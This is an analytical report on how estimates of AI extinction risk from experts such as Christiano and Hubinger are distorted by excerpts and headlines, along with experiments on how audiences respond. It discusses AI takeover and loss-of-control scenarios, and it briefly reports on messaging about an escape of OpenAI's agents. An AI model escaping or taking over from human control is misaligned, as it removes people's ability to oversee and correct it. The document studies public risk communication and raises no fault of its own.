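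If many people followed his advice, later surveys of company staff would be harder to interpret. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If 150 of those 400 resigned and nobody replaced them, 250 of the remaining 850 would hold that view. Surveys before and after the resignations would show the share falling from 40% to 29%, which could be mistaken for growing confidence among the people closest to the technology, although nobody had changed their mind.

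Resignations of this kind were already happening. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any human. He could have answered a survey of Anthropic staff in early August, but not one in October. People who resign are also freer to speak, so the public could hear more alarm from former employees while surveys of current employees recorded less.

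Pollsters could reduce this problem by following individuals instead of companies. If they kept surveying everyone who worked at a leading developer on a given date, including those who later left, they could tell changes of opinion from changes of staff.

### Whether worry comes before study or after it

Much of the case that selection explains safety specialists' high estimates assumes that they were worried about AI before they studied it. Specialists can reply that their estimates are high because they examined the arguments, and that other researchers would give high estimates too if they spent as much time on them.

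The available evidence fits both accounts. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, but Grace and colleagues warn that they may have thought about it because they were already concerned. In the Harvard audience, newcomers' estimates rose within an hour or so, which is some evidence that hearing the arguments raises concern. But before the talk, the people who knew the arguments best gave no higher estimates than the others, as one would expect them to if study steadily raised concern. Everyone who chose to attend may already have been worried.

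In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither specialists nor superforecasters moved much closer to the other side's view during the tournament, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. This is some evidence against the idea that the arguments reliably persuade anyone who studies them, since the superforecasters' estimates should then have risen substantially. Some participants blamed fatigue and the written-comment format, so a better discussion might have had more effect.

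Bengio's history fits neither account neatly. He worked in AI for decades before he became worried, so worry didn't bring him into the field. He had also known about the warnings for years, but he says it took a surprising advance in AI to make him accept them.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure people's estimates before they choose what to study. They could ask students starting doctorates in machine learning to estimate the probability of extinction, then ask them again every year, including those who leave the field. If future safety specialists already gave higher estimates at the start, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If they started with the same estimates as their classmates and diverged later, selection by prior worry would be a poor explanation. The influence of worried colleagues could still explain the gap, because people who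 move into safety work have new colleagues as well as new things to read.

To isolate the effect of the arguments, researchers could pay a random half of a group of machine-learning scientists to spend twenty hours studying the best ones for and against extinction risk, and pay the other half to study an unrelated subject. They would ask both halves for estimates several months later, when any pressure to please the organisers had faded. A lasting difference would show how studying the arguments changes the estimates of people who hadn't chosen to study them.

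Even proof that safety specialists worried about AI before they entered the field wouldn't show that they are wrong. Someone who became an earthquake engineer out of fear of earthquakes may still know more about them than most people do. Selection makes specialists' estimates an unreliable guide to what AI researchers in general think, but the specialists' arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

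## Cases in which an expert's estimate was excerpted

Few members of the public read surveys of AI researchers. They are more likely to see one expert's estimate in a headline or short clip taken from a longer statement. Readers can check an excerpt against the original on five points: the outcome, the number, the period, any conditions, and the speaker's caveats. The cases below attracted a lot of attention and aren't a random sample, so they show how excerpts can change a statement but not how often this happens.

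### Two numbers from one podcast

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety specialist who had led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, appeared on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. The nearly two-hour episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), spent about two minutes on the likelihood of death by AI, according to its chapter list. Much of the rest was about how to make AI safe.

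Podcast hosts asked Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, how likely he thought a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that superhuman AI could kill everyone, had been a guest about two months earlier. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) has the fullest account of Christiano's answer. He gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He expected a slower transition than Yudkowsky did, with perhaps a year of accelerating change, so that many disasters "may feel like AI problems" because they come soon after AI. Overall, he put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at about 50/50, which is the figure in the headline.

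These are estimates of two different outcomes, but most headlines gave only one. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, gave the estimate for a takeover. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of that range. Business Insider gave 50%, as did TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* and Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*. A reader who saw all five headlines might have thought that Christiano had revised his estimate.

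Four of the five articles gave both numbers. Cuthbertson gave only the 50/50 figure and introduced it as a significant chance that AI would lead to the destruction of humanity. Bove printed the two figures one after the other without the explanation connecting them, so readers couldn't tell how the outcomes differed.

Christiano had already published a clarification. On 27 April, six days before most of these articles appeared, Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, separated dying from having a bad future, and dying because of AI from dying of something else during the rapid change that AI brings. He explained in the comments that he wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. His main estimates were:

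| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure, 46%, is close to the podcast's 50/50, but it covers much more than mass death. If most humans die in 20% of cases, at least 26 of the 46 percentage points, more than half, must come from futures in which most people are still alive after those ten years. Anyone who took the 50% headlines to mean a 50% chance of extinction more than doubled Christiano's estimate that most humans would die, and even that estimate included outcomes short of extinction, because he counted "most" as anything over half.

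He also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. He described them as best guesses with "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. None of the five articles mentions the post. The post wasn't easy reading even for people who follow the subject. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents the list as charts because its author found them easier to understand.

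Excerpting distorted the 10–20% figure less than the 50/50 one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had already listed him at 10–20% in March, weeks before the interview. The 10–20% figure also came with a description of the outcome, whereas readers had to interpret "doom" for themselves.

The podcast's own promotion was alarming too. Hoffman, one of the hosts, promoted the episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* by quoting the 10–20%, admitting that the odds were "low(ish)" and telling readers that "This is not a drill." Christiano said he took the possibility quite seriously, so a reader worried by Bove's headline had understood him fairly well.

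### "More than 10%" within a decade

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly in a post that *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces in full. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

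The post is unusually complete for social media. It gives the outcome (all humans dead), the period (ten years) and whose estimate it is. It includes no condition, so Hubinger was presumably giving his overall estimate, taking into account whatever people do to prevent the disaster. The number is only a minimum, so someone who believed the chance was 60% could truthfully have written the same thing.

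Maxwell also reports that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low. This remark does not appear in the full text of the post, so Hubinger presumably made it in another post. An outlet could therefore reproduce his most famous post in full and still omit his main caveat.

Several outlets reported the number correctly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than" in the headline, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both that phrase and the ten-year period. Ali (2026) wrote "greater than 10%" in one of the earliest summaries. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reposted a BBC report that gave the number and period in its first sentence and covered the risk from the models in its second.

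Maxwell dropped "more than" from the headline, which turned a minimum into an estimate, although the article quotes the original wording. She also wrote in her opening sentence that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post doesn't include that condition, and adding it makes his warning sound milder, as though he were describing only what would happen if nobody took precautions. She did keep the caveat about existing models.

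Two other headlines gave no number. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) also used the plural "researchers", which is defensible because Coxon had said much the same. Its subheading has "within the decade" where Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", a small change that could move the deadline from 2036 to 2030. NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the ten years with "Soon", but its summary gives the number and period correctly.

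*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) made the largest change. In the posts that these outlets quote, Coxon gave a date but no probability, and Hubinger gave a probability with a later date. The headline combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and credits both to Coxon. The article contradicts the headline by attributing the probability to Hubinger and giving the period as the next decade. It also omits Hubinger's view of existing models and shortens "not yet have a plan" to "no plan".

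If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4%. By moving the date, the headline would then give a figure more than double the risk for that period. Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the risk, and someone who expects superintelligence very soon might put most of it in the first few years.

Leaving out the caveat about existing models probably did less harm than changing the date. A person can consistently think that today's AI is safe enough and that its successors may kill everyone. A reader who didn't see the caveat might be frightened of current chatbots, but would still understand what Hubinger expects over the next ten years. Someone who saw only the caveat would badly underestimate how much danger Hubinger expects.

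The plainest headlines about this post were also accurate. Hubinger stated his belief publicly, with an exclamation mark, in support of a colleague who was accusing their employer of gambling with people's lives. Readers alarmed by the CBS headline were responding to what he meant.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

The day after Hubinger's post, Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and he thought the industry was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. If people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die". In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and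 15% over the next three, and said that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a model.

Christiano's new estimate of 15% was more serious than his 2023 estimate of 22% for an AI takeover, because it covers only three years, while the earlier one had no end date. A headline that compared the two numbers without their time periods could have led readers to think he had become less worried.

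Chivers (2026) built the summary of *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* around the words "meaningful risk". The summary correctly gives the outcome as loss of control, but the headline is about extinction. Christiano had written that most people could die, which is close to extinction but not the same. "Meaningful risk" also does not specify the size of the risk. Some people who read of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophe "in the very near term" would probably guess a number well above 4%.

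Two months later, Christiano gave a spoken version of his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a 99-minute video interview published with a transcript, so anyone can check a clip against the full conversation. He said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead, without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

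Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned the first answer into a single figure. That is a reasonable reading, but "more like 10% than 1%" only indicates a rough size. In terms of ratios, the board member's September estimate of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is two and a half times 4%. A reader who compared the headline with the footnote would conclude that his estimate had more than doubled in two months. It may have, because he told Patel that the danger had been on his mind over the last few weeks in particular, but his words don't establish it.

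The article itself does well on the rest of the checklist. Constantin includes the higher risk if developers race ahead and the condition on the one-in-three figure. She also reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, but the headline identifies him only as an OpenAI board member. Cuthbertson's "ChatGPT creator" had a similar problem, since Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Both job titles are relevant, but they also suggest inside knowledge or official backing that the estimates didn't have.

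Readers could confuse several numbers in the interview if they were excerpted carelessly. The one-in-three chance is of building superintelligence, not of losing control of it. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence, and the risk without any slowing were above 10%, the risk once superintelligence existed would have to be above 30% (because 1/3 × 30% = 10%). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's position as a 50% chance of disaster if people "press ahead as fast as we can". Accurate reports of the same views could therefore include 10%, 33% and 50%, each under different conditions.

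### Hinton and Kokotajlo

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, has also given more than one estimate, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote two side by side in *The Problem*. In one, Hinton says that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from an April 2024 question-and-answer session, he says he actually thinks "the existential threat" is more than 50%.

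The two estimates could be consistent. The 10% is for a definite outcome by a deadline, while the other figure is quoted without either. Hinton may also have meant the 10% as a cautious number suitable for officials, which would explain "actually" in the second quotation. A headline writer could make him sound moderate or desperate by choosing which genuine quotation to use.

Speakers sometimes shorten their own estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said on *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme, that there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*, he answered "extinction" when asked to clarify. "Something similarly bad" could cover many other outcomes. After the clarification, a reporter could fairly write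 "70% chance of extinction", although it is unclear whether Kokotajlo meant to drop those other outcomes or was just naming the main one.

### Why experts' estimates lose their meaning

Experts often leave out what their usual listeners already know. When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, other safety specialists would have assumed he meant future systems much more capable than today's, but most people take "AI" to mean the products they already use. His remark about existing models clarified what he meant, but it was separate from the original claim.

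The Bankless hosts used Yudkowsky's view as the starting point for their question to Christiano, who replied that his own view was a little less extreme. His estimate of 10–20% was moderate in that conversation, but it shocked newspaper readers who had never heard of Yudkowsky and had assumed the risk was zero.

Jargon that looks like ordinary English is easily misread. "Doom" sounds like death, but Christiano included futures in which most people survive. In his 2023 post he wrote that an "AI takeover" needn't kill anyone and might not be "an objectively terrible future". "X-risk", short for existential risk, usually covers more than extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids the problem in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) by stating at the start that he uses "x-risk" only for extinction caused by AI. Even a one-sentence definition like this rarely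 fits in a clip.

Grim asides also read differently in print. Christiano told Bankless that people would most likely die after deploying AI everywhere, and that if all those systems were for some reason trying to kill us, "they would definitely kill us". OpenSea's *Bankless AI Alignment Problem*, a sales page for artwork based on the episode, has a looser version of the remark that includes "oh ya". Christiano was making a point about how much control people might hand over, and his claim applies only if the systems are trying to kill us. Al-Sibai kept that condition but printed the remark directly under a headline containing "AI Apocalypse", where a reader could easily take it as a prediction.

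Tom's Hardware added its own joke to a 10% risk estimate, writing that it was "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds", a reference to an American football team. The comparison would make 10% easier for some readers to picture, but it would suggest to others that the warning wasn't serious.

When a speaker gives an estimate before its condition, an excerpt can drop the condition without changing a word. Christiano said there was a 50/50 chance of doom, then added that he meant shortly after human-level AI. Three years later he gave the one-in-three chance of superintelligence before adding "if we do not slow". Speakers could make the condition harder to cut by putting it first, as in "If developers don't slow down, there is a one-in-three chance".

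Excerpts can also make experts sound less worried than they are. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that journalists read an early version of a 2019 essay by Christiano and concluded that the risk of a sudden or violent AI takeover was relatively low. Christiano's wording allowed this reading. People who remember only the frightening headlines may overestimate how often excerpts exaggerate experts' concern.

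### Whether experts should publish a number at all

Some engineers objected to Hubinger's number itself, not to how the press had reported it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed AI causing an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. He contrasts this with COVID, where epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study. He points out that Hubinger left university in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years in the work he described. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should explain them publicly, but he wants them to do so without numbers.

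The software engineer Bryan Cantrill is more worried about fear spreading. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses that as a student he and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was loose. People screamed and pulled out cables, and the pranksters couldn't undo the panic. In a passage that Coelho Mollo (2026) shared, Cantrill argues that the public has to trust domain experts to some extent, and that when experts spread fear, it travels further than any later evidence. The comparison is imperfect because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger says he believes the danger is real. Still, a sincere warning can also cause panic, and a later correction may not reach everyone who heard it.

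Other critics thought the warnings drew attention away from better questions. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argues that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss nearer risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, considers extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation of those ten days in September "absurd and irresponsible". These objections would apply almost as well to warnings that gave no numerical estimate.

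Gold is right that the numbers have less authority than they seem to, and Christiano agrees with much of this. In 2023 he wrote that only one of his estimates, the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, was even related to his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring to it. Newspapers reported the numbers without that caveat, which was in his blog post.

Experts also mislead people when they say too little. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and express fear in private, which would make insiders seem calmer than they are. The commenter on the draft report also complains that some experts state only the bottom of their range because it is easier to defend, so readers never learn the real estimate and become attached to the lowest number. Hubinger's ">10%" is open to this criticism, and on this view he should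 have said more.

Gold suggests warning in words instead, but "serious risk" is as vague as the "moderate risk" in opinion polls. For example, Christiano put "meaningful risk" in the main text of his September statement and 4% in a footnote, and Chivers' summary quoted the words. Many readers would have found the number less frightening.

People also need a rough idea of how large the risk is to decide what to do. Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he should be, but he explains why mathematicians might help by noting that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Someone can reason this way without knowing the true probability, but they have to think in probabilities, which the statement "AI is dangerous" doesn't allow. Gold's point about missing evidence also applies to people who dismiss the risk, because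 they have no record of past cases to support a figure near zero.

A reasonable compromise is for experts to give a number when asked, call it a personal judgement, and state the outcome, time period and condition in the same sentence. That would have prevented much of the confusion over "doom" in 2023. Some errors would remain, since Hubinger did most of this in two short sentences and one headline still got the date wrong and named the wrong man.

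## Experiments on what people take from headlines and excerpts

Comparing a headline with its source shows which words the headline left out, but not what readers believed afterwards. Someone who reads that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 may overlook the date, distrust the speaker or remember only that an expert is worried. To learn what readers believe, researchers have to show people different versions of a message and ask them all the same questions.

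Several teams have tested alarming messages about AI, and most found that the messages raised concern a little. These experiments are only indirect evidence on the complaint that excerpts make experts sound more alarmist than they intend. That complaint is about what the audience thinks the expert meant, but the teams asked people for their own views of AI. A reader who understands that Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, but thinks he is wrong, would appear unaffected. The teams also didn't compare any clip with the full discussion it came from.

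### Headlines about extinction

The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), consisted of three online experiments run between February and June 2024. It had 10,800 participants, 1,500 living in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits. To keep the headlines uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the New York Times.

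The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that rise could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

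The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone who thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't expect it to, could still give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But where they spell out how these headlines affected beliefs about catastrophe, they give results for the capability question, which doesn't measure a reader's p(doom).

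The experiments also tested a common objection to warnings about extinction, that they distract people from nearer dangers. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third, which had more participants, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

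This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individual readers care less about misinformation or job losses. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, because a reader can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, as an editor must when picking a lead story.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communication and advocacy groups, argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

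### Articles and videos

People's estimates seem to change more after a whole article or video. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks. The Observatory surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read or watched one of ten real news items and videos. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Estimates shifted by a similar amount in the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard. Neither survey had a comparison group or a follow-up to check whether the effect lasted.

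Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, the participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable if opinions had really changed than if they hadn't. For AI's effect on society, the ratio was over 147,000. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive for losing control of AI, the topic closest to human extinction.

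A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that the text itself causes the change. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI or to a control group. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings the most. Among its readers, 9% chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing "extremely low" was about a third of the control group's.

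Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect. So an alarming message can frighten some people and make others doubt it. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts may have affected the results.

AI experts may be harder to persuade. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, they were slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

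More people also now think of AI as an extinction risk than when the earliest tests were run. In December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI when asked for three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Existential Risk Observatory has since found that 34% of the American public name it. People who have already heard the warnings may react less to another one, as the better-informed members of the Harvard audience did.

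### Whether the full version is calmer

Whether a full discussion would alarm an audience less than an excerpt seems to depend on what else the discussion contains. People who object to an excerpt usually assume the full discussion would have been less alarming.

Extra detail alone doesn't reassure people. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment within Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. Half read a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI. The others read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. Concern was 0.14 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale among those who read the full descriptions, a difference that could have been due to chance.

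The longer descriptions mostly added reasons to worry. For superintelligence, the short version mentioned AI that might shape civilisation in harmful ways, whereas the long one ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. The experiment therefore tested vividness, and the result counts against the idea that a more vivid outcome automatically produces more fear. Similarly, when Hou and colleagues' main experiment gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, it made little difference whether the wording was human-like ("how they think") or mechanical ("the mechanisms behind them"). Neither experiment paired a vivid outcome with a stated probability, so neither shows whether an image of everyone dying makes people ignore a stated probability of 10%.

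Counterarguments seem to affect readers' estimates of AI risk more than detail does. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans, who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one argument. In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, with an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

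That reversal is some of the better evidence that an excerpt can alarm people more than its source. A clip that includes a warning but omits the objections to it resembles the second format. But the first poll was tiny, and AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments or not. The results were also noisy. As a control, some people read an argument that treated the possibility of AI contributing a lot to music as a threat to humanity, and they rated it about as compelling as the real arguments.

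Johanna's experiment, which used random assignment, supports the same conclusion. The article that described both the dangers and the efforts to reduce them raised risk ratings less than the one that described only the dangers. Much of Paul Christiano's 2023 podcast interview was about how to make AI safe, so a clip of his estimate alone would be closer to the article about dangers only, and the full episode would be closer to the article that covered both.

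The opposite can happen when the whole piece is a warning. In a second study of 350 Americans in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles tended to make more people name AI as a likely cause of extinction. The link with length was weaker for videos. Someone who hears an hour of detailed argument that AI will kill everyone may well end up more worried than someone who saw one minute of it.

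### Whether caveats reach the audience

Health researchers have studied lost caveats more thoroughly, because news stories often report a link between two things, such as wine and cancer, as though one caused the other. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 312 press releases from nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). For about half the releases, they proposed adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, unless the release already had one. They checked 2,257 resulting news stories.

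Such a caveat appeared in 15% of stories when the release had been assigned to include one and in 10% when it hadn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial probably understates the effect, because the press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested sentences and some of the other releases already had a caveat. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by whether the final version contained the caveat, it appeared in 20% of stories based on releases that had it and in none of the others. This second comparison isn't randomised, but most journalists probably had no other source for the caveat.

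Some news stories include the caveats, but about four in five leave them out. Experts still have a reason to include them, because press releases with the suggested caveats in the same trial attracted about as much coverage as the others.

Adams and colleagues note that journalists usually write the story, while sub-editors, who are one step further from the source, write the headline. This would explain why most of the articles about Christiano's podcast gave both of his numbers but only one in the headline. When the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, the share of news headlines that matched it rose slightly, from 52% to 56%.

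Some exaggeration begins before journalists are involved. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, cite earlier findings that many of the exaggerations in health news were already in university press releases, which scientists approve. Podcast hosts are a similar source of exaggeration when they promote an episode with its most frightening number.

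Adams and colleagues measured what the news contained, not what readers believed. They relied on earlier research into which phrases readers tell apart, and so treated "can increase cancer risk" as a strong claim, like "increases", and "may increase" as a cautious one. If the distinction carries over to AI, readers would take a headline that AI "can" kill everyone as a stronger claim than one that it "might". Omitting a condition such as "if developers don't slow down" is a bigger change than switching the verb, but no result here shows how much it changes a listener's guess.

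Adding the missing context later may not undo the first impression. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) describe a well-known effect in which misinformation continues to influence people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. In their second experiment, they found no evidence that explaining why the false information had appeared made the correction work better. The effect is directly relevant to the headline that falsely credited Hubinger's number to Jacob Coxon. Most clips, though, contain the speaker's real words and lack only a condition or a definition. People may find it easier to add a missing fact than to discard a false one, so the effect could be weaker for clips.

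### Trust in the speaker and the outlet

A job title such as "head of alignment science" could make a rough guess sound like a measurement. The April 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory gives some idea of how much trust matters. Fifty people saw each of seven items, and most of the outlets had the trust of more than 80% of their participants:

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (percentage points) |
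|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 |
| CNBC | Over 80% | 9 |
| CNN | Over 80% | 9 |
| The Economist | Over 80% | About 8 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 8 |
| Fox News article | 55% | About 4 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About 4 |

The Observatory concludes that trusted outlets have more influence. But the two Time articles are at opposite ends of the table, and the Fox News video did about as well as The Economist. The content of the items and chance differences between groups of 50 could explain as much as trust does.

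The effect of fame is also hard to isolate. In the Observatory's first study, a CNN video with Stephen Hawking's name in the title was especially effective, and one reader of Otto's summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another reader pointed out that the video is mostly an interview with the author James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

A speaker's credibility also depends on the audience. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of liberals and conservatives. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the escape of OpenAI's agents, and both groups found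 this account much more persuasive. These were focus groups without a control, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that everyone will believe an estimate because it comes from an executive.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for beneficial uses of AI. There is no such consensus to tell people about on the risk of extinction from AI.

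In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. Participants read that experts gave "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction. Before reading anything, they had given a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. One commenter suggested that people had moved towards the experts' number, which for many meant lowering their estimates.

If that explanation is right, an expert's number can reassure people who had feared something worse. A clip of Hubinger's ">10%" might then raise the estimate of someone who had assumed the risk was zero and lower that of someone who had guessed 50%. Quoting "substantial" without the 5% would also make experts sound more worried. AI Impacts didn't test the word and the number separately, so the explanation remains a guess.

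### Testing a clip against its source

Short videos reach far more people than research papers do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one video sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel had just over 8,000 in total across 2025 and 2026.

Most of the evidence above comes from participants paid to read. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Someone scrolling on a phone reads less carefully and may miss a condition even when the clip includes it. Video could also have a stronger emotional effect than text, though the evidence conflicts. Otto reports that videos raised estimates of extinction risk more than articles did, but the videos and articles had different content. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with long and short texts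 in an experiment on international relations, and the video didn't produce the strongest emotional response.

A direct test would start with a recorded interview in which an expert estimates the risk. Before the experiment, the expert would write down a probability for a defined outcome, by a set date, with any conditions. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups:

- a one-minute clip containing the estimate
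- the full recording
- the full transcript
- only the expert's name and job title

Every participant would guess the probability that the expert had written down. The last group's guesses would show what people assume before they hear the expert, since some may expect anyone with "AI safety" in their job title to predict doom.

Suppose the expert wrote 10%. If the median guess was 30% after the clip and 12% after the full recording, the clip would have made the expert sound much too alarmist. If the median was 30% after both, the expert would need to speak more clearly, since the editing wouldn't have caused the misunderstanding. If the median was 4% after the clip, the clip would have made the expert sound too calm.

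Asking only for the probability wouldn't show why participants guessed wrong, so they should also say what outcome the expert was describing, by when and under what condition. If most clip viewers thought "doom" meant everyone dying, the likely cause would be that the clip left out the expert's definition. If they recalled the outcome and the number correctly but still guessed too high, they may have been reacting to the image of catastrophe or assuming that the expert privately feared worse. The clip group could then read the transcript and guess again, to test whether context corrects their impression.

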